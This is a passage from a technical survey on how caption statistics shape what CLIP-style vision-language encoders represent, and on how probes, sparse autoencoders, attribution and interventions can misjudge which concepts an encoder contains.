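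What they count also matters. Suppose that, among a million captioned photographs, 400,000 show the sky and 4,000 show a zebra. If 4,000 captions mention the sky and all 4,000 zebra photographs have captions that mention the zebra, both words appear in 0.4% of captions. But caption presence, the share of photographs showing something whose captions mention it, is 1% for the sky and 100% for the zebra. Co-occurrence is a third measure, which compares how often two words such as "zebra" and "grass" share a caption with how often they would by chance.

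### Common words and favoured concepts

Attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B's captions, so Schrodi and colleagues attributed object bias to caption presence (how often captions mention a concept when the image shows it) rather than word frequency. Most of the 98 released models they surveyed had a positive MOAD, which indicates object bias. However, they did not measure caption presence in LAION-2B, which would require knowing what the images show.

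Object bias did not predict how well a model recognised attributes. Models trained on more than 140 million pairs were generally less biased than those trained on fewer, but among the models with more training data in particular, bias had no clear relation to attribute accuracy. Models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better.

One reason may be that MOAD doesn't measure how accurately an encoder represents a factor. Another is that the 98 models differ in size and training data, which may matter more than object bias. In the same survey, models with a larger modality gap performed better, but the relation reversed once Schrodi and colleagues controlled for such differences. Similar controls might change the result for object bias.

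### Concept frequency and zero-shot accuracy

In zero-shot classification, the model compares an image's embedding with the text embedding of each class name and picks the most similar. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, related accuracy on this and similar tasks to how often each concept appeared in training. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and studied ten CLIP models, along with 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

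$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency}).$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore adds about the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that take 90,000.

The main count includes a training pair only if the caption names the concept and an image-tagging model also finds it in the picture. The count therefore depends on both how often a concept appears in images and how often people name it when it does. The trend also held for counts from captions or images alone. Dividing the combined count by the image count would estimate how often captions name each concept when it is pictured, as far as the tagger is reliable.

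The paper instead reports the share of pairs in which image and caption have no concept in common, which ranges from 5% in LAION-400M to 36% in YFCC-15M. These figures greatly understate caption omission, because a caption that includes "zebra" but omits the tree behind it still counts as a match. LAION-400M's figure is probably low partly because its creators discarded pairs with low CLIP similarity.

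Models recognise concepts more accurately when they appear more often in the training data, and near copies of test images don't fully explain this. When Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million samples most similar to the test images from a 200-million-pair dataset, accuracy fell but the trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs. Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise, which neither test rules out. The paper's test of 290 especially rare concepts, for example, includes the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which many people couldn't name. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower on these 290 concepts than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

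Word counts can also miss synonyms and include other meanings of a word. A search for "tiger" also finds captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, used one language model to list synonyms and another to discard irrelevant captions. Frequency counted this way still correlated strongly with accuracy. CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet was 60% to 80%, depending on the model, but it scored below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake.

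*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by changing how often a model trains on rare concepts. With half as many training samples as RECLIP, a way to train CLIP with less compute, its sampling method gave better accuracy on rare ImageNet classes and lost almost no accuracy on common ones. This supports the idea that frequency itself matters, but some common classes still had low accuracy.

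When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to use a substitute for how often a concept appears in it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compares the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on each emotion with how common the emotion's name has historically been in written language. Accuracy correlates with word frequency in several languages. But emotions with common names may also be easier to see in a face, and nobody outside the companies can check the training captions.

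None of these correlations is direct evidence of feature suppression, because rarity alone can weaken a feature, as in Liao and colleagues' model.

### Measuring co-occurrence

Two rare words seldom share a caption simply because both are rare. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of captions that contain word $a$ and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both words. Suppose that 10,000 out of ten million captions contain "banana", and that "bowl", "chair" and "microphone" each appear in 20,000. By chance, each of these words would share $10{,}000 \times 20{,}000 / 10{,}000{,}000 = 20$ captions with "banana".

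| Word | Captions it shares with "banana" | Ratio to chance | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 400 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Chair | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Microphone | 2 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The three words are equally common, so only co-occurrence separates them.

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie used PMI to build a test set called GenPairs. They selected 200,000 pairs of words from LAION-400M's captions, each consisting of an ImageNet class and one other word for something that can be drawn. The words in some pairs never occurred together in training. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev turned it into a picture. Qu and Xie then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class in each picture. For example, the model classified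 a picture of a rifle with a muffin on its stock as "Dutch oven".

| PMI measure | Correlation with accuracy | Accuracy gap between the top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all word pairs in the caption | 0.99 | 18 points |
| Selected pair only | 0.97 | 14 points |

A correlation of 0.99 must describe averages over groups of images, since the model's answer to a single image is either right or wrong. Average accuracy therefore follows PMI closely, though many individual images will depart from the trend. Larger models helped little; for the selected pair, the gap was 14.8 points in the smallest of four models and 13.4 in the largest.

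Qu and Xie's PMI values are all negative, which looks odd beside the example above. Their formula divides word counts by the number of distinct words, and pair counts by the number of possible word pairs, where the usual formula divides both by the number of captions. With 400 million captions and natural logarithms, this lowers every value by the same amount, about 19, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Under the usual formula, their value of −23.0 for "muffin" and "rifle" would be about −4, and their −16.3 for "chart" and "pot pie" would be about 3.

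### Recognising an object or guessing it from its company

Qu and Xie acknowledge that an image generator may draw unusual combinations badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each. Accuracy still correlated with PMI, at 0.75, and the gap was 10 points. Bad drawings of the main object can't explain this result, because it came from a real photograph.

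Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs reduced the gap on new ones to 1 point. It made little difference to results on GenPairs, so the model seems to have learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual combinations in general.

High accuracy on common combinations doesn't show that CLIP has recognised the object. It may identify a banana at breakfast partly from the pancakes and coffee, which would be missing in an unusual setting. The earlier calculation with colours and shapes shows why training could allow this, since encoding both features adds little when one usually predicts the other. Breakfast scenes without bananas would test this, because a model that relies on context should detect bananas in them too often.

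*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers searched two standard collections of captioned photographs for combinations of objects that had never appeared together in a CLIP model's training data. The model ranked the right photograph for a caption in its top ten nearly as often for these combinations as for familiar ones. It was slightly worse at finding captions for photographs.

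Success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' individual frequencies, so the rarer object limits performance. For two objects that occur 1,000,000 and 100 times, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 100} = 10{,}000$, far below their ordinary average of about 500,000.

The two studies set different tasks. In Wiedemer and colleagues' test, the caption names both objects, and recognising one may be enough to put the photograph in the top ten. In GenPairs, the model must name one particular object, and the other can mislead it. Wiedemer and colleagues' combinations also come from ordinary photographs, which rarely include anything like a muffin on a rifle. When a photograph has more than two objects, they count the combination as new if its objects never all appeared together, even if every pair did.

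### What people leave out of captions

People tend to leave out what they think the reader already knows or doesn't need, a habit called reporting bias. *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two photographs that share the caption "A dog runs with a tennis ball in its mouth". The caption is true of both but leaves out the dog's colour and whether the dog is on grass or snow.

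In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for four kinds of information that people usually leave out of captions, such as how many cats are in a group or that a photograph contains no parrots. They searched LAION-2B for keywords and checked samples by hand, because "right of" also occurs in "right of way". They estimate that 1.7% of captions give a count that the image shows, 0.2% describe what comes before or after, 0.1% describe a spatial relation, and 0.1% use negation. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

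These are still overall frequencies, but any photograph of two objects shows a spatial relation, so captions must very rarely mention the spatial relations in their images. A controlled study by Kamath and colleagues gives better evidence that captioners choose to leave information out. They asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them adapted from existing datasets. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

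| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions that request all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Count | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People included more counts and positions when asked for them, as in the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions. Negation and temporal information became common only when people were asked for them. Requiring longer captions did not have the same effect, because people wrote more of what they already tended to mention.

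OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on LAION data, did badly on most of the matching tests. Five model sizes scored 26% to 31% on spatial relations (chance is 25%) and 52% to 59% on before-and-after order (chance is 50%). They did better on counting, scoring 43% to 64% (chance is 11%), although the counting images came from LAION. Across 32 combinations of model size, dataset size and training length, more computation did not improve spatial or temporal accuracy and improved counting only slowly. One would expect this if extra web data brings more captions with the same omissions.

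The link between captions and accuracy is weak evidence about cause, though, because it rests on only four skills. "Left of" may simply be harder to learn than "three". The negation scores of 12% to 13% are well below the 25% expected from guessing. Each question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", and only one names an attribute the object lacks. A model that ignores "not" will choose an attribute the object has, which is always wrong. The low scores therefore suggest that the image encoder recognises the attributes but the model mishandles the text.

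### The OpenCLIP case study

After their controlled experiments, Cai and colleagues studied two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They chose 146 concepts in 15 groups, such as animals, colours, textures and emotions, and collected up to 200 Flickr photographs of each concept. The models had to choose the right concept for each photograph from those in its group, with only the concept's name as the prompt.

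On average, each colour appeared in 2.16% of captions and each object in 1.63%. Photo-editing effects such as sepia averaged 0.0118%, and stereotypes such as "gangster look" averaged 0.0003%. Both models performed better on animals and objects than on emotions and character traits, which rarely appear in captions.

Cai and colleagues warn that this comparison does not separate caption coverage from how often the concepts appear in images, how hard they are to see, or how well the prompts fit. Their rates are shares of all captions, so they don't measure caption presence. The trait labels include "cheater" and "deserving", which no photograph can establish. Some groups also contain overlapping labels, so even an encoder that represented faces perfectly could do badly at choosing between "bored" and "tired".

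### Objects away from the centre

A model can recognise an object in the middle of a picture and miss it near the edge. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs of a household object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The task was only to identify what was in the picture, from four options: the object, the furniture, both, or a distractor. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre of the picture.

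| Model | Correct, object near the centre | Correct, object off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| SuperCLIP ViT-L/16 | 60.9% | 11.8% |

All 17 models were less accurate when the object was off-centre. Off-centre objects may also be harder to see, for example under a table, so Chew and colleagues placed small images of a fixed size on textured backgrounds and changed only their position. The two OpenCLIP models they plotted were again less accurate away from the centre.

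Chew and colleagues then used SpLiCE, a method that approximates an image embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of a few words. For a picture of a dog and a table, "dog" was among the words with the highest weights when the dog was in the centre, but not when it was at the edge. The network's vectors for individual image patches still attended to objects near the edge, while the summary vector that becomes the final embedding attended mainly to the centre. They conclude that the model loses the objects near the edge when it combines the patches.

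This would mean that information about off-centre objects is lost at the output. The evidence is incomplete, because SpLiCE can find a concept only where the image and text embeddings align, and attention maps show where a network takes information from but not what it keeps. Drawing red boxes around the objects raised off-centre accuracy from 33.5% to 73.5% in one model but lowered it from 31.9% to 21.8% in another. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and captions tend to name the subject, so captions may mention central objects more often. Chew and colleagues did not train models to test whether this causes the bias.

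### What a low zero-shot score can mean

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes a zero-shot prompt as a linear probe whose weights come from the text encoder. Unlike a trained probe, a prompt tests only the direction the text encoder produces for its phrase, so a failed prompt doesn't rule out the other directions.

A linear probe can score much higher than text embeddings when both are applied to the same image embeddings. *Align or Fail* (2026) reports that, on embeddings of image regions from the vision model DINOv3, a linear probe reached 57.3% and fixed CLIP text embeddings reached 28.8%. This is an extreme case because DINOv3 did not learn its features together with those text embeddings, but CLIP's own image and text embeddings can also be misaligned. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions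 that linear probes use to read an object's colour from each. After they applied a linear map to the text side, the similarity between the directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

Sometimes a class scores poorly because the prompt uses an uncommon name for it. "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION's captions as "cash machine", the name of the ImageNet class. When Parashar and colleagues replaced class names with their most common synonyms, accuracy rose substantially for several classes, including this one. The image embeddings did not change, so the encoder had captured more about cash machines than the original score suggested.

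## What interpretability methods can find when a concept is missing

Interpretability methods can appear to find a concept that an encoder never encoded, which makes the encoder look better than it is. A prompt with an unusual class name can have the opposite effect.

### Probes and correlated factors

If each of ten colours appears with its own particular shape in 90% of that colour's images, a probe on an encoder that represents only colour can name the shape 90% of the time. It needs only one rule per colour, such as "red means circle". If every colour instead appears equally often with all ten shapes, only a tenth of the red images show circles, and the probe's accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance.

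A more powerful probe would do no better. The embedding depends only on the colour $c$, so any probe gives the same answer for every image of one colour. Its accuracy on the shape $s$ can't exceed

$$\sum_c p(c)\,\max_s\, p(s \mid c),$$

where the probabilities describe the test images. This ceiling is 90% for the correlated images and 10% for the independent ones. As with the colours in Causal3DIdent, only a score above the ceiling is evidence of more than the correlation. On the correlated images, even an encoder with perfect information about shape would beat the colour-only encoder by just ten points. Before counting a probe's score as evidence of encoding, a researcher therefore has to break the correlation between the factor and anything else that the embedding may contain. Cai and colleagues pointed out the same problem for variables that captions omit.

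Colour and shape need to vary independently in the probe's training images as well as its test images. Suppose an encoder represents colour strongly and shape weakly. If the two are correlated in the training images, a probe for shape can reach 90% accuracy with colour alone and may mostly ignore shape. It would then do badly on images where they are independent, even though the embedding contains information about shape. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature. When both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

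Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how much equally accurate probes for concepts in two language models can differ in this respect. Klein edited the input text to change only a correlated attribute, such as a restaurant review's opinion of the food when the probe was meant to measure its opinion of the service. The table shows the average shift in the probe's score for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, as a share of the gap between the two classes. All the probes were close to the best in accuracy.

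| Concept the probe should measure | Attribute that the edit changed | Shift after training on text with a 90% correlation | Shift after training on text with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54% to 83% | 2% to 28% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9% to 42% | Within 8% of zero |
| Negative review | First person | 11% to 22% | Within 8% of zero |
| Negative review | Negation | 3% to 12% | Within 8% of zero |

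Ordinarily, negative reviews use the first person about as often as positive ones. The probes relied on it only because Klein had selected training texts in which it was associated with negative reviews. A correlation in the probe's training data is therefore enough to mislead, whatever the model learned. The evidence comes from linear probes on language models, and some of the machine-written edits changed more than the intended attribute. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that accurate concept classifiers often rely heavily on features that accompany a concept but are, in the paper's judgment, unnecessary for it.

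Removing correlations from a set of photographs takes a lot of data. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, and each colour appears with its usual shape 90% of the time. Each unusual combination then makes up about one image in 900. To collect 100 images of every combination, a researcher would have to search about 90,000 images and discard most of them. The final set would be balanced only for colour and shape, so a probe for shape could still be detecting texture or background.

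### Strong and weak features

Even when factors are independent, some methods find only the features that cause the most variation in a representation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the network described earlier that learned an easy and a hard feature, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one only about 5%, although the output layer reads both in the same way.

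Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, can lose the hard feature. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues first kept only the top two directions. The network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

Comparisons between networks have the same bias. Representational similarity analysis measures whether two networks place the same pairs of inputs close together. By this measure, a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks much like one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Two contrastive encoders that score as similar might likewise share a few strong features and differ in many weak ones.

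To check that the hard feature mattered, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the network's internal representations along each feature's direction. Shifts along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature, and only extremely large ones affected its answers about the easy feature. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing those about the easy one, as one would expect if the hard feature accounts for less of the variance.

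Learning order accounts for part of the difference in how much variance the easy and hard features explain. Training the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, partly because a network can encode a complicated feature in several ways. A linear probe could already read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so training could improve that accuracy by at most two percentage points, even though it greatly increased the share of variance that the feature explained.

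The feature a network learns most easily isn't always the one it represents most strongly. In experiments with image networks trained to name colour, texture and shape, both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, learned colour most easily. The ordinary networks also represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly. All these networks were supervised, so the size of the effect in contrastive models is unknown.

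### What a sparse autoencoder can add or miss

A sparse autoencoder receives only the image's embedding. If a red circle and a red square have the same embedding, they activate the same dictionary entries, so the entries can't be used to distinguish them.

The dictionary may still appear to contain shapes. Suppose one entry is active for exactly the red images. In the correlated data, 90% of those images show circles and 90% of circles are red, so the entry's F1 score as a circle detector, which combines these two rates, is 0.9. A person who looked at examples would mostly see red circles and could easily label the entry "circle". On images where color and shape are independent, the F1 score would be 0.1.

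An autoencoder can also miss concepts that the embedding contains. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, and leaving out a concept adds error in proportion to how often the concept appears and how much of the embedding's squared length it takes up. Leaving out a concept that appears in one image in 10,000 and takes up 10% of the squared length adds the same average error as leaving out one that appears in one image in 1,000 and takes up 1%. A small dictionary will therefore tend to leave out rare or weak concepts, which contrastive training is also likely to encode poorly.

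Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found such a frequency effect in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the model's middle layer. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them.

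The researchers then checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own dictionary entry, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A dictionary with $N$ entries in use had an even chance of including a concept that made up slightly less than $1/N$ of the text. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion words or word parts would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use.

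Templeton and colleagues stress that the model can represent a concept without a dedicated entry. Entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the model's own training data or in the dictionary's, because the two datasets were very similar. This difference is crucial for a suppressed concept. Training a new dictionary on many examples of the concept would help, since an entry could then appear only if the model had encoded the concept or something correlated with it.

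For CLIP, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared dictionaries with human labels instead of word counts. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they looked for up to three entries that together were active on the right photographs. The matches were well below those of linear probes on the same embeddings, so the dictionaries had recovered only part of what the embeddings contained. (Bird attributes go together by species, so the probes' scores may include some guessing from correlated attributes.)

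Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an autoencoder with random weights. They also used an image editor to make pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and checked whether the matching entries switched on or off. For one common type of autoencoder, the matches kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches apparently responded to something that accompanies the attribute, rather than to the attribute itself.

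In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlations between concepts by generating sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They then trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on two language models. Probes identified the concepts better than autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9 between two concepts, though the probes' scores began to fall after 0.5. Most dictionary entries in the autoencoders responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several entries, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten.

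Other methods, such as SpLiCE, describe CLIP's representations with words from a fixed list. They return words even when the right one is not on the list. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) notes that its method must then use a more general word or combine several less relevant ones. A longer list reduces this problem, but if the image encoder left out a concept, words for it would still match only features correlated with that concept.

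### Credit for a correlated stand-in

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. For images, the simplest kind produces a heat map of the pixels that affected the output most. If the colour-only encoder matches a picture of a red circle to its caption, the heat map will highlight the circle, since that is where the red pixels are. An encoder that used only shape could produce a very similar map.

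Methods that assign credit to named features have a different problem. SHAP, which is widely used for tabular data, is based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. Suppose a model outputs 1 for red images and 0 for all others, and it is shown a red circle. How much credit colour and shape each get depends on whether the calculation keeps the usual correlation between them when one is unknown.

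| | Correlation kept | Correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected output, only shape known | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected output, only colour known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to colour | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Credit to shape | 0.4 | 0 |

When shape and colour stay correlated, shape gets nearly half the credit even though the model ignores it, because knowing the shape makes it easier to guess the colour. Breaking the correlation makes the credit correct for this model, but doesn't show that another model would also use colour.

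Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once agree with the model it describes, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. When two features are interchangeable, some equally good models will rely more on the first and others on the second. A ranking must therefore change between models, disagree with some of them, or leave the two features tied.

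When two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their ranking up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over many retrained models, which gives stable rankings but reports interchangeable features as tied. The evidence is mostly from tabular data, and a search found no test on CLIP with planted interchangeable features. But contrastive encoders behaved the same way in Xue and colleagues' simulation, where some runs learned the class and others learned an equally strong irrelevant factor. Few researchers could afford to retrain a large image-text model often enough to detect this.

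A concept can also receive credit for one that nobody has labelled. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, analyse models that predict an outcome from a list of known concepts when unknown ones also matter. In the simplest case, the outcome depends equally on one known and one unknown concept, both with variance 1 and correlation $r$. The best prediction from the known concept then gives it a weight of $1+r$ instead of 1. From their general formula, the accuracy on a yes-or-no outcome is

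$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{(1+r)^2}{1-r^2}}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Weight on the known concept | Share of the unknown concept that the known one can't predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 64% | 85% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 75% |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 64% | 65% |

The known concept has the same effect on the outcome in every row, but its weight is four times as large in the first row as in the last, so the weight is a misleading measure of the concept's importance.

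Parisini and colleagues call it "frustration" when an unknown concept's relations to two known concepts conflict with the relation between those two. For example, in photographs of gulls and terns, white upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern was more common with white upperparts and less common with the gull-like shape. They trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings with white upperparts and gull-like shape as known concepts, and compared its concept directions with those in a sparse autoencoder. Adding the wing pattern to the known concepts reduced the conflict.

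The statistical support is weak ($p = 0.049$, from ten splits of the data). The autoencoder can also find only concepts that are in the embedding, so the method can reveal concepts missing from the researcher's list but not concepts that CLIP never encoded.

### Interventions and null effects

Changing an object's shape but not its colour directly tests the colour-only encoder, whose embedding would stay the same. Interventions inside the network are harder to interpret. On correlated images, the direction that a probe finds for "circle" in this encoder is really the direction for "red". Removing it would make the model worse at matching pictures of circles to captions about circles, which could be mistaken for proof that the encoder represents circles. An intervention on the embedding therefore needs the same check as a probe, using images in which shape and colour vary independently.

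Even a direction that corresponds to one concept can affect others. Mueller and colleagues found that although most dictionary entries responded to only one concept, changing a single entry's activation often altered several concepts in the model's output. A strong response to a concept was therefore a poor predictor of what changing that entry would do.

If an intervention has no effect, the concept may be absent, but there are other possible reasons. The researcher may have chosen the wrong direction or layer. The model may have a second copy of the information that makes up for the loss. It may also encode the concept without using it for the output being measured. If the concept is weak, its effect may be too small to measure in a similarity score.

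Averaging can also hide an effect. In Klein's restaurant reviews, some edits to the opinion of the food raised the service score and others lowered it. For probes trained on text with no correlation, the median of the average shifts was 7% of the gap between classes. The median size of the shifts, ignoring their direction, was 25%, compared with 6% for smaller edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. A report of a null result should therefore give the size of the individual changes and show that the same intervention works on a concept the encoder is known to represent.

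### Which colour belongs to which object

CLIP's difficulty with "an orange square and a blue triangle" is a case where an encoder contains information that matching doesn't use. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to name an object's colour, and the probes scored 96% on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings. None of the colour-object combinations in the test set appeared in the probes' training set, so the probes couldn't have memorised them.

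One of their datasets contained a shortcut that a probe could exploit. In PUG:SPAR, which shows pairs of computer-generated animals, the left animal always has a blue or grass texture and the right animal a red or stone one. A probe that could locate the animal would only have to choose between two textures instead of four. The researchers made a new version, PUG:SPARE, with random positions and eight attributes. Accuracy on image embeddings was 95%, compared with 99% on the original, so the shortcut had not produced the result.

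Another test used crowded scenes, each with many green spheres and red cubes. Half the scenes also contained a single red sphere, which shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. Text prompts and an untrained CLIP network both did no better than chance. An encoder that only counted colours and shapes might detect the red sphere because red objects would outnumber cubes by one, but it would have to count very precisely.

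The linear map that improved caption matching is a matrix $A$ on the text side, so the similarity is $f_{\text{image}}(x)^\top A f_{\text{text}}(t)$. Koishigarina and colleagues trained it with captions whose colours had been swapped as extra negatives. Accuracy at choosing between the right caption and a swapped one rose from 58% to 95% on simple shapes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE, but accuracy on images of single objects fell slightly. Without the matrix, swapping the colours in a picture would have had almost no effect on CLIP's choice of caption, and it would have been wrong to conclude that the image encoder hadn't encoded the swap.

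Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define how much a representation reveals about which features belong together. Let $O$ list which of the possible objects, such as a red square or a blue circle, are in the scene, and let $Z$ be the representation. The binding information is

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

the reduction in uncertainty about the objects once $Z$ is known. The researchers can calculate $H(O)$ for synthetic scenes and use a probe to estimate $H(O \mid Z)$. A probe's expected loss on new images can't be lower than $H(O \mid Z)$, so $H(O)$ minus this loss is a lower bound on the binding information.

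The main test used DINOv2, an image-only model, on scenes with 18 coloured shapes each. There were 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects.

| Part of the representation | Probe | Binding information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% |
| Vectors for all image patches | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% |

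Some of this information comes from knowing which colours and shapes are in the scene. Without that part, the linear probe recovered only 0.3 bits and the deep network recovered 13.9. A researcher using only a linear probe would have concluded that the summary vector contained almost no binding information. Examining only the summary vector would also have missed most of the information in the patches.

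Linear probes did much better in Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, but those scenes had two objects instead of 18. Adding objects lowered the probes' accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings from about 90% to about 60%. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on scenes with seven colours and seven shapes. Probes found 47.7% of the binding information beyond the features themselves, and 56.4% in a version with higher-resolution images. However, these probes received both CLIP's summary vector and an average of its patch vectors, so the figures don't describe the embedding that CLIP compares with text. The researchers caution that a model may be unable to use information that a probe can decode.

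### A test that separates the explanations

An experimenter who controls the images and captions could avoid most of these errors in one study. Suppose rendered images vary in six factors with ten equally common values each, so that no factor rules out more negatives than another. Captions always name two of the factors, name two others 20% of the time, and never name the last two. For each value of one always-named factor, one of the never-named factors takes a particular value 90% of the time. The other never-named factor is independent of everything else. The experimenter trains several models, rotating the factors through these roles.

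After training the network, the experimenter trains linear and nonlinear probes to predict each factor, using new images in which all six factors are independent. The experimenter tests the probes at several layers and at the final embedding, then repeats this with an untrained network of the same design. The experimenter also trains a second set of probes on images with the original correlation to show how misleading ordinary data would be.

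| Part of the design | Wrong conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Factors that captions always name | A missing factor must be absent, when the probe is simply too weak to find any factor |
| Factors that captions sometimes name | Leaving a factor out of most captions has the same effect as leaving it out of all |
| Factors that captions never name | Any factor that is visible in the images will be encoded |
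| Rotating the factors' roles | Captions made a factor readable, when it was just easier to see |
| Independent images for probes | The encoder represents a factor that a correlated one merely predicts |
| Correlated images for probes | A high score on ordinary data is enough to show encoding |
| Untrained network | Training encoded what random weights already pass along |
| Several layers | The network never encoded a factor that it lost near the output |
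| Nonlinear probes | A factor is absent because a linear probe can't read it |

The untrained scores are necessary because a random network can score differently on different factors, as Chen and colleagues found for small and large digits. Probing several layers and testing captions that differ in one factor help distinguish the four states described at the start: absent, weak, lost at the output, and not aligned with text. To identify weak factors, the experimenter should also measure how much of the embedding's variance each factor explains.

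The uncaptioned factor with the 90% correlation would give the most informative result. If the encoder represents only the captioned factor, the probes should score about 90% on correlated images and 10% on independent ones. If it also represents the uncaptioned factor, the score on independent images should be clearly above 10%. The test set has to be large enough to detect a small increase. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a 10% score is about 0.9 points, so a true score of 11% couldn't be reliably distinguished from chance. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.3 points.

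None of these measurements shows why a factor is missing. If captions sometimes name the missing factor, the experimenter could train another model on the same captions but give all the images in each batch the same value of an always-captioned factor, so that the always-captioned factor no longer helps with matching. If the missing factor then becomes readable on independent images, competition from the always-captioned factor had kept it out. If captions never name the missing factor, the experimenter could instead add it to the captions and leave the images unchanged.
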